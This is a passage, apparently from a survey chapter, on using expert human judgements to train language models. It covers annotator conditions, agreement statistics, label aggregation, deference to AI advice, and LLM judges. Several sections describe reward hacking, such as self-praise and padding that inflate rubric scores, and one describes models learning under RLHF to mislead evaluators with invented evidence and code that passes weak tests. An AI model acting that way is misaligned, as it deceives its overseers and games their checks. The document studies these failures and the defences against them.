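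### Working conditions and their effect on labels

AI developers often recruit specialists through intermediaries such as Mercor and Surge AI. According to the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, Mercor has more than 100,000 professionals in its network and advertises $110–250 an hour for doctors and $60–150 for lawyers, compared with an average of $31 for AI trainers in general. Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply. Surge AI says it has hundreds of thousands of workers.

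The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each a day, or little more than an hour's work at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour. If most contractors work about that much, each contributes only a few judgements, which leaves little data for checking any one contractor's work.

Applicants first have a video interview with an AI avatar. Bianet reported in 2026 that these systems assess how quickly and clearly applicants speak as well as what they say, and that Mercor claims to accept 1–2% of applicants. Such an interview may favour people who speak fluently, so the low acceptance rate doesn't show that Mercor selects for good judgement.

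A communications specialist told Bianet anonymously that a client had drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Under that pressure, a lawyer or doctor may skim answers and judge them by length or confidence instead of checking the content. She also said the rubrics kept changing. If a developer pools labels from before and after a change, annotators who followed their instructions will appear to disagree. Another worker lost his job without notice when a two-year project ended for his whole team of 30. A replacement team would have to learn the standard again. These are two people's accounts, and neither shows how much label quality suffered.

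Contractors for Mercor must install time-tracking software. In a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Mint in January 2026, a company spokeswoman said some contractors had been caught using AI to critique the AI. A developer who buys such a critique pays a specialist's rate for an LLM's judgement, including its bias towards flattering or long answers. A ban on such tools, like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, doesn't detect the people who break it. Tracking software may detect some of them, but it can't show whether a person who spent ten minutes on an answer read it carefully.

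### Where expertise changes the label

Writing offers one of the clearest comparisons between the judgments of experts and other readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people and language models write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. The people had trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual professional qualification for creative writers in the United States. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 other college-educated readers chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which were which.

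The researchers tested models that had only received instructions and examples, and models that they had also fine-tuned on an author's complete works. In the table, a value above 1 means that readers favoured the AI text, and a value below 1 means that they favoured the human text:

| AI text and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted: closer to the author's style? | 0.16 | 1.06 |
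| Prompted: better written? | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style? | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Fine-tuned: better written? | 1.87 | 5.42 |

These are odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than they are. In the quality comparisons involving fine-tuned text, experts chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time (an odds ratio of 1.87) and general readers chose it 70% (5.42).

For prompted text, the two groups disagreed about which writer's work was of higher quality. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would push a policy towards prose the experts disliked, and adding more of those choices would strengthen the effect. For fine-tuned text, both groups favoured the same writer and differed only in how strongly.

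Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons judges gave. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, and what imagery or syntax contributed to the meaning. However, the same 28 experts had written the human excerpts, and although nobody judged their own work, they may have favoured a style their programmes teach.

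In medicine, experts and patients often judge different things. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physician-written answers full marks for accuracy, style and precision, while patients gave the same answers 2.1 to 2.5 out of 5 for clarity, trust and emotional tone. Both groups could be right, since an accurate answer can be hard to follow. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated medical answers from several models. The laypeople rated all the models favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete.

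Expertise therefore matters most when outsiders can't see a fault, or when professional training has changed what a person values. It matters less for routine checks, such as verifying some steps of the medical calculations in *From Scores to Steps*, and developers can save money by giving those checks to non-specialists. Asking patients whether they understand an answer is also better than having a doctor guess.

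### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of items on which two people give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would occur even if both ignored the responses and guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes a response. If both raters pass a share $q$ of responses, then $p_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

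Suppose two clinicians judge 100 responses and agree on 74 of them:

| | Each passes 50 | Each passes 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 37 | 67 |
| Both fail | 37 | 7 |
| They disagree | 26 | 26 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.19 |

In the first case, kappa is $(0.74 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.48$. In the second, it is $(0.74 - 0.68)/0.32 = 0.19$. The lower figure reflects the clinicians' disagreement about which responses to fail. When each passes 80 responses and fails 20, they agree on only 7 of the failures, so a developer looking for harmful responses would get two very different lists.

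OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that mental health clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, and describes this as "fair" reliability. That range corresponds to kappas of 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians passed about half of the responses, but 0.09 to 0.28 if they passed 80%. OpenAI doesn't give the pass rate, so the figure is compatible with moderate agreement beyond chance or with hardly any. The company tested deliberately difficult conversations, which may have kept the pass rate well below 80%.

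HelpSteer3-Preference has much higher figures. Wang and colleagues used quadratic-weighted kappa, which suits scales because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often one annotator answers $i$ and another answers $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen by chance. A disagreement between votes of −3 and 3 counts 36 times as much as a disagreement of one point. Agreement was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code.

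However, the researchers calculated these figures after keeping only the three closest votes on each pair and removing pairs where those three spanned more than two points. Such a filter can greatly inflate agreement. If three annotators each choose one of the six strengths at random, their weighted kappa is about zero. The filter removes 72% of the pairs, and weighted kappa on the rest is about 0.8. With five random annotators, at least three votes always fall on the same side of the scale, so the filter removes no pairs, and the three closest votes give a weighted kappa of nearly 0.9.

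HelpSteer3's annotators were clearly not guessing, because reward models trained on their labels learned to recognise correct answers. But the kappas can't show how reliable the annotators were. Science specialists could still be more consistent than general annotators even though the two groups' kappas are nearly equal, because the filter could hide a difference and the groups judged different prompts. Kappas for the unfiltered votes would be more informative.

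### Errors and differences of professional opinion

Some of the disagreement that filtering treats as noise comes from experts who hold different views of good practice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences. They then rated 360 AI responses to people with mental health problems on eight five-point scales, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

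The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It was 0.27 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on the separate scales. Values under 0.40 count as poor agreement.

Agreement was lowest on whether a response made the limits of an AI system clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. When psychiatrist A gave a 4, C gave the same response a 2 in 96% of cases. The two were consistently applying different standards. In interviews, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while for A it was enough that the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

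The low correlations overstate the disagreement in one respect. If most responses deserve similar scores, even small differences between raters produce a low correlation. The average deviation between raters was 0.60 points for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The paper also describes 5 on its harm scales as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so readers can't tell from C's high scores on those scales whether C considered the responses safe or dangerous.

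Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements. That is true of the underlying values, but a developer can still decide which rule the model should follow. If a rubric says "reminds the user that it is an AI", A and C will probably agree on whether a response does so, even if they still disagree about whether it should. Someone has to choose the rule openly, though. Averaging scores of 4 and 2 conceals that choice and produces a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's view.

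Several checks help to distinguish error from opinion. When two pharmacists disagree about a dose, a reference book can show which of them is right. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a wrongly ordered pair as an error, but accepts different ratings that leave the order unchanged, such as "good and normal" from one annotator and "good and bad" from another. It also helps to ask the same annotator to rate an item again. If an annotator gave it 2 one week and 4 the next, the ratings would be little evidence of that person's standard.

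In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions about values without having a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority judgment of harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### Combining judgements that disagree

Majority vote is the simplest way to combine labels, but it fails when most annotators make the same mistake, as when two lay users outvote a pharmacist on a dangerous dose. *RA-DPO* (2026), which trains models to detect sexism, uses the majority label but duplicates training pairs on which at least five sixths of annotators agree. This gives more weight to both reliable labels and easy cases.

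Discarding disputed items removes many errors, but it also removes difficult cases on which a model may most need guidance. The effect depends on how much agreement is required. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* used a team of six experts and accepted a label if at least two agreed. If all six rate the same item on a scale with five or fewer levels, at least two must agree, so the rule would exclude nothing.

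A third option is to give more weight to reliable annotators. The Dawid-Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's accuracy together:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels.
2. Estimate how often each annotator matches those labels.
3. Recalculate the labels, with more weight on accurate annotators.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

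For a yes-or-no question with balanced errors, an annotator who is right with probability $a$ gets the weight $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time gets 2.94, and a lay user who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the pharmacist would outvote up to seven such users.

The model infers accuracy from agreement. If lay users share a preference for warm answers, the model will treat a pharmacist who keeps contradicting them as unreliable and give the pharmacist's judgments less weight. Calibration items with known answers can prevent this because they measure the pharmacist against the facts instead of against the other annotators.

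*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a weight $w$ to each comparison instead of each person. If the model's current estimate is that the reported choice matches the true preference with probability $p$, the probability of the label becomes

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

The label counts in full at $w = 1$ and carries no information at $w = 0.5$. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and lowers the weight of the minority that don't fit, so it could also reduce the influence of a correct but unusual expert judgement.

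Discussion lets a pharmacist show the others what they overlooked, which no formula can do. It works best for factual errors, because people can correct them once they see the evidence. It helps less with differences of philosophy, as the psychiatrists' practice session suggests. Participants may also agree because one of them is senior or persuasive, so each expert's judgement is worth recording before the discussion starts.

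Finally, developers can train on the distribution of experts' views. Suppose 60 of 100 psychiatrists prefer a response that explicitly reminds the user they are talking to an AI, and 40 prefer one that doesn't. The loss that Liu and colleagues proposed for graded labels can use 0.6 as its target, which trains toward scoring the first response $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$ points higher than the second.

This preserves the disagreement in the reward model, but not necessarily in the policy, because training with a small $\beta$ exaggerates a modest lead. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first response's share would rise from a half to 98%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can select one acceptable answer and lose the others. Developers can avoid this by training separate reward models for different groups or letting users choose between styles, but neither approach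 is sensible when experts disagree about a fact, such as a maximum dose.

### Persuasive answers and time limits

None of these methods can find a fault that every annotator missed, and training can make faults harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training has this effect, using two small open models. One answered questions about long passages and defended its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs.

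RLHF barely increased the share of correct outputs, but evaluators approved more outputs overall. In question answering, with one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

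The study's conditions made this outcome more likely. Evaluators had three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, so few could have read it all. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which they chose to imitate the evaluators' habits. Wen and colleagues' study doesn't show what would happen with specialists who have plenty of time. But the paid annotators who lost time on each task worked under conditions closer to the study's than to those of an unhurried expert review.

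Experts also run out of questions that expose faults in capable models. *Dagens PS* describes a mathematician working for Surge AI who designs problems that he believes no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT answers them in half an hour. When an answer is almost entirely right, an expert needs more time and more specialized knowledge to find what is wrong.

McAleese and colleagues proposed giving reviewers an AI assistant. They asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. They then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, by RLHF on contractors' ratings of its critiques. CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT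 also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims. In 2024 this was a promising result for human supervision with AI help. But as the deletions show, the help also changes the work. A reviewer who starts from a finished critique mostly judges it and may spend less time looking for what it missed.

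### Experts who defer to the AI

Later studies have tested how well people resist mistaken advice. In *EduPanel*, the experts first rated the videos alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. Their average error against the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. A researcher had seen the AI's comments when setting the reference scores, which may account for part of the improvement. Measured against references based only on the experts' own blind ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Practice could also explain some of the gain, because no control group rated the videos twice without AI help.

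Dong and colleagues secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. The experts knew that the assistant could be wrong and had instructions to verify its claims, but they clearly disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors. They caught 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off. On average, the experts could detect unreliable outputs, as the paper says, since they agreed less with the planted scores than with correct ones. An annotation project that relied on them to stop errors would still let more than half through. However, the experts seldom changed their own ratings, so many of the errors they failed to reject didn't affect their final scores.

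The main danger seems to be showing people an AI's conclusion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, with no clear gain on the others. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning were less accurate than unaided raters when the model was wrong. Showing raters two opposing verdicts seemed to reduce the problem.

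Paying annotators for good performance may not solve this problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators had a weak tendency to report too few errors in labels that an AI had filled in, and that this tendency was stronger among those with a favourable view of AI. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. These studies didn't all use specialists, and a doctor may resist bad medical advice better than a layperson, but the *EduPanel* results suggest that experience doesn't remove the problem.

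AI assistance can also make agreement statistics misleading. Among Dong and colleagues' experts, Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles several raters, rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the system helped, but agreement also rises when experts move towards the same wrong score. In a tiny trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique rated a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The first group agreed more closely, but the ratings don't show which group was right.

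Developers already use AI to help collect preference data. In ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), reward models ranked the responses before human annotators saw them. This saves time, but if annotators tend to accept the suggested order, the next reward model learns the last one's preferences from data labeled as human. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators reviewed records of AI agents' work only if an LLM judge had flagged an error in them. They could reject false alarms, but they couldn't find errors in the unflagged records.

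A safer procedure is to collect the expert's own judgement first, then show the critique and record any change. Developers can add planted errors, as Dong and colleagues did, to measure how much each expert defers. Checking whether assistance improves the labels also requires reference answers from experts who haven't seen the AI's output. According to *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), flawed reference labels can exaggerate the benefit of assistance and hide over-reliance. If a radiologist and the AI both miss a tumour that is also missing from the reference, the evaluation counts their shared answer as correct.

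## Training on a small amount of expert data

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than experts can supply. A run that goes through 12,500 prompts five times, generating eight responses to each prompt every time, needs 500,000 scores. At the pace of the lawyers in JudgmentBench, scoring that many responses against rubrics would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. Developers therefore collect a few hundred or a few thousand expert judgements and try to get more use out of each one.

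### Extending expert judgements

Developers can use a small set of expert comparisons to train a reward model. They can first fit the model to a large set of general comparisons, then continue training it on the expert pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then use it to score the policy's outputs throughout training. With so few expert pairs, the reward model may learn to reward a cue such as length instead of learning the experts' knowledge. Its scores also become less reliable as the policy changes.

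A probe is a cheaper kind of reward model. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a small language model a question, a response and one rubric criterion. They left the model unchanged, took its internal activations at the last token as a vector $h$, and trained only a linear classifier on them:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

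Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the response meets the criterion. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, labels for 1,000 questions gave a macro-F1 of 0.834, 100 questions gave 0.805, and 50 gave 0.767. For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fitted the probe to 500 labelled responses. At JudgmentBench's cost of about $10 per rubric score, having lawyers label 500 responses would cost about $5,000. Xie and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o, which cost $2.43, so it remains untested whether a probe learns a specialist's judgement as easily.

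Developers can also have an LLM judge score the responses in the training run, and use the expert labels to choose, tune and check the judge. Experts mark a sample of responses against the criteria. Developers compare each candidate judge's verdicts with the experts', then revise its instructions or fine-tune it. Checking the judge takes few labels, since 400 are enough to measure an agreement rate of 80% to within about 4 percentage points.

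But an agreement rate doesn't show which way a judge errs. If it wrongly rejects a good point, the policy misses some reward. If it wrongly accepts a bad one, the policy can learn to produce more of the same. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on medical prompts:

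| Judge | Agrees | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

DPO can train directly on experts' choices between responses from the current model. But after a few updates the policy writes different answers, and the old pairs no longer show its current mistakes. Online DPO avoids this by labelling new pairs throughout training, but experts can't label them fast enough, so a model has to do it. The quality of that model matters as much as it does in RLHF. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a weak reward model as the labeller. Judged by that reward model, the trained policies often beat the starting model more than 90% of the time, even when their accuracy on general benchmarks had fallen by more than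 10 points.

### Mixing expert judgements with other rewards

Developers usually combine expert judgements with other signals, such as users' ratings, a safety score and programmed checks. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) add up three scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

An LLM judge gives each response a rubric score, $s_r$, and an overall grade, $s_g$. The third score, $s_c$, is the share of programmed checks, such as a word limit, that the response passes. The checks are exact but narrow, and the overall grade can reflect qualities that the separate criteria miss. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics in these experiments, and no experts took part. Training on the combined reward raised Qwen3-4B's score from 29.4 to 35.9 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and from 70.0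 to 76.4 on WritingBench.

The weights in such a sum can decide which response wins. Suppose response A gives the paracetamol limit and the warning about cold remedies in dry prose, while B is friendlier but omits the warning:

| Signal | A | B | Original weight | Changed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's rubric | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Predicted user rating | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
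| Safety score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Programmed checks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With the original weights, A scores 0.8150 and B scores 0.8075. Moving 0.02 of weight from the pharmacist to the users puts B ahead, with 0.8145 to A's 0.8070. In a group of these two responses, GRPO would give the higher-scoring one an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however small the gap.

A signal's influence on the reward depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary. If a rubric has a weight of 0.40 and its scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, while user ratings have a weight of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the ratings have 2.5 times as much influence as the rubric. Adding a signal can therefore unintentionally weaken an existing one, as OpenAI believes happened in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. To prevent high user ratings from offsetting a failed safety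 check, a developer can set the whole reward to zero when the check fails.

### How policies exploit a reward

The reward only approximates what the experts want. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a response plus an unrelated error, and both vary by the same amount. The highest-scoring response then tends to have both high quality and a favourable error, and on average half of its lead over the average response comes from the error. Stronger optimisation favours responses with larger errors. True quality can start to fall when the easiest way to raise the score, such as padding, makes the answer worse.

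Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration of this overoptimisation in 2022. They used a "gold" reward model to measure true quality and optimised against another reward model. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), optimising beyond a certain point lowered the gold score.

Rubrics have the same weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the reward. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and another added 0.5 if the response had a particular feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the policy started at 42.8 and reached 47.4 without a planted bias, but fell to 36.1 when self-praise earned the bonus.

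The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when the rewarded feature had been more common in good answers early in training, probably because training reinforced the two together. Features such as length and warmth are therefore a concern, because they often accompany good advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied biases that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the policy had newly met according to its judge and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while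 the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

About a third of the wrongly accepted criteria had several parts, and the response met only some of them. For instance, a judge might accept an answer that gives only the limit when the criterion is "states the 4-gram limit and warns about cold remedies". PRBench's rule of one requirement per criterion would prevent this. In most of the other cases, the response only implied what the criterion required or only touched on the same topic.

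A better judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

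In the rubrics, 90% of the weight rewarded including something and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. The policy could therefore gain more by adding material than by checking it. An automated pipeline generated these rubrics, and models made all the comparisons, so the result doesn't show that doctors would prefer the starting model. But HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics have a similar imbalance (76% against 23%), and the researchers found the same pattern there.

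### Defences

Experts can correct the reward if they keep reviewing the policy's latest responses. The highest-scoring responses are the most useful to show them, because the judge's exploitable mistakes are concentrated there. Developers can use the corrections to retrain the reward model, revise the judge's instructions or add criteria.

Other experts, whose labels are never used for training, can compare the current policy's answers with the starting model's. They should not see the rubric, since it might lead them to overlook the faults it misses. At JudgmentBench's cost of $4 per comparison, 200 comparisons would cost $800 and measure the win rate to within about 7 percentage points.

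Between expert reviews, a stronger judge can give an early warning that the policy is exploiting the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used such a judge, from a different model family, to rescore the policy's responses every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the other judge's fall, exploitation is likely. A constant bias in either judge can't cause this divergence. But if both judges favour length, both scores can rise as the answers grow, and the comparison would miss the problem. The paper's method, rubric dropout, leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the policy never trains against the same list twice.

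Stopping early also limits the damage, if developers can tell when to stop. In *Autorubric* (2026), rubric scores rose during the first three passes through the data and then declined. But with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' training reward kept rising long after quality had peaked, so it gave no reason to stop. They propose a signal that needs no other judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric $C$ in view, and the researchers compute

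$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the policy's average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the frontier models' rubric score. Since it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

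Using several judges does not always work better than using one. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Averaging the ratings of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.307, which was worse than using DeepSeek alone.

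The combination's score rose to 0.347 when the researchers ignored the responses on which the two judges strongly disagreed, about 5% of the total. They did this by replacing each such response's reward with the group average, which makes its advantage zero. Their best method also gave more weight to confident ratings and reached 0.364.

Responses still grew too long during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to 97%. The same judge agreed with the frontier models on 92% of medical criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, so accuracy on single criteria doesn't prevent wordiness. Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314.

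### How small a judge can be

Because the judge has to score every response, a smaller one saves a lot of computation. Xie and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions with judges of different sizes. The policy's rubric score, as GPT-4o measured it, was 0.232 before training:

| Judge | Macro-F1 on a fixed test set | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
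| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe trained the best policy and took 2.3 hours to judge responses, compared with 25 hours for the 8B model that wrote out its verdicts. Larger probes were more accurate on the test set but trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many responses in a group nearly the same extreme score, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. GPT-4o supplied the probes' labels and graded the policies, but people also preferred the best policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 examples. The study covers only one family of policies.

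Other studies also found that judge size mattered less than expected. *EvoLM* (2026) tested judges with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The 1.7B judge produced the best policy, which scored 69.3% on a set of benchmarks. The policy trained with the 0.6B judge scored 67.9%, and those trained with judges larger than 1.7B scored between 66.5% and 69.0%. In *EvoLM*, the model that wrote the rubrics was also being trained and could adapt to a weak judge, whereas a doctor's rubric is fixed. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32B judge was competitive with a 235B one.

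The form of a judge's verdict can matter almost as much as the judge's size. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies with a 3B and a 20B judge. For one policy, replacing the 3B judge with the 20B one raised the HealthBench score from 0.140 to 0.158. Keeping the 3B judge but having it give its verdict before its critique, instead of after, raised the score to 0.153. When the critique comes first, a weak judge's mistakes in it may lead to a wrong verdict. Although ratings from 0 to 10 were not consistently more accurate than yes-or-no verdicts, they trained slightly better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, probably because they produced fewer ties.

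These results don't establish a minimum size. A small judge can check whether an answer mentions a formula, but it may not be able to make finer distinctions. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), weak judges couldn't distinguish expert human writing from a strong model's in any of the three genres tested. The safest test for a developer is to train a policy briefly with each candidate judge and have experts compare the results.

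### Choosing what experts see

Developers can also save expert time by choosing which items to have labelled. Uncertainty sampling, which *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to Lewis and Gale's work in 1994, picks the items the current model is least certain about. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) applies the idea to preference pairs by selecting those in which the reward model gives both responses similar scores.

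Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead look for large differences. They train a group of small reward models and use their average score $r$ and standard deviation $s$ for each response. One of their methods picks the pair with the largest gap under the most favourable assumptions:

$$(r_1 + \beta s_1) - (r_2 - \beta s_2)$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and three responses have scores of $2.0 \pm 0.2$, $1.9 \pm 0.2$ and $-1.0 \pm 1.0$. A rule that favours near-ties picks the first two responses. This formula picks the first and the third, with a gap of 4.2. The reasoning is that policies learn more from clear contrasts. Melikidze and colleagues report equal or better results with as few as one-sixth of the labels, which came from an LLM.

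The most valuable pairs for experts to label are those where one answer has a serious fault that the reward model misses. Selecting near-ties or clear contrasts doesn't target these pairs directly. An LLM judge can usually label clear contrasts, and near-ties may be two good answers that differ only in matters of taste, so a specialist's choice between them may teach the model little.

Disagreement between model judges can also help decide which items experts should label. In query-by-committee, one of the strategies listed in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), several models judge each item and people label those on which the models disagree. The responses that Liu and colleagues ignored would be natural candidates. In a run with 500,000 responses, 5% is 25,000, so experts could label only a sample. Experts also need to see some items on which the judges agree, because judges can share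 mistakes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, for example, made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions.

*RLTHF* (2025) combines AI and human labels:

1. A language model labels the whole data set.
2. Researchers train a reward model on those labels.
3. They use the pattern of its scores to find the labels that are most likely to be wrong.
4. People correct these labels, and the process repeats.

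The paper reports that using 6–7% of the human labels gives accuracy comparable to that of a fully human-labelled data set. For 10,000 comparisons at $4 each, that would cut annotation costs from $40,000 to about $2,600. Google's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) claims much larger savings in training data for detecting unsafe advertisements. Deciding whether an advertisement breaks a policy is a narrower task than judging open-ended advice, so developers shouldn't expect the same reduction for advice.

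Careful selection does not always help. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large difference in reward. This gave no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per training cycle, though it did prevent some severe losses of general ability in one small model. Selection may have helped in Melikidze and colleagues' study because they chose among responses from 30 different models, whereas Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single policy, which are probably more alike. The extra computing time would be easier to justify if each label came from a doctor, but only if selection improved the result.

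### A few experts or many general annotators

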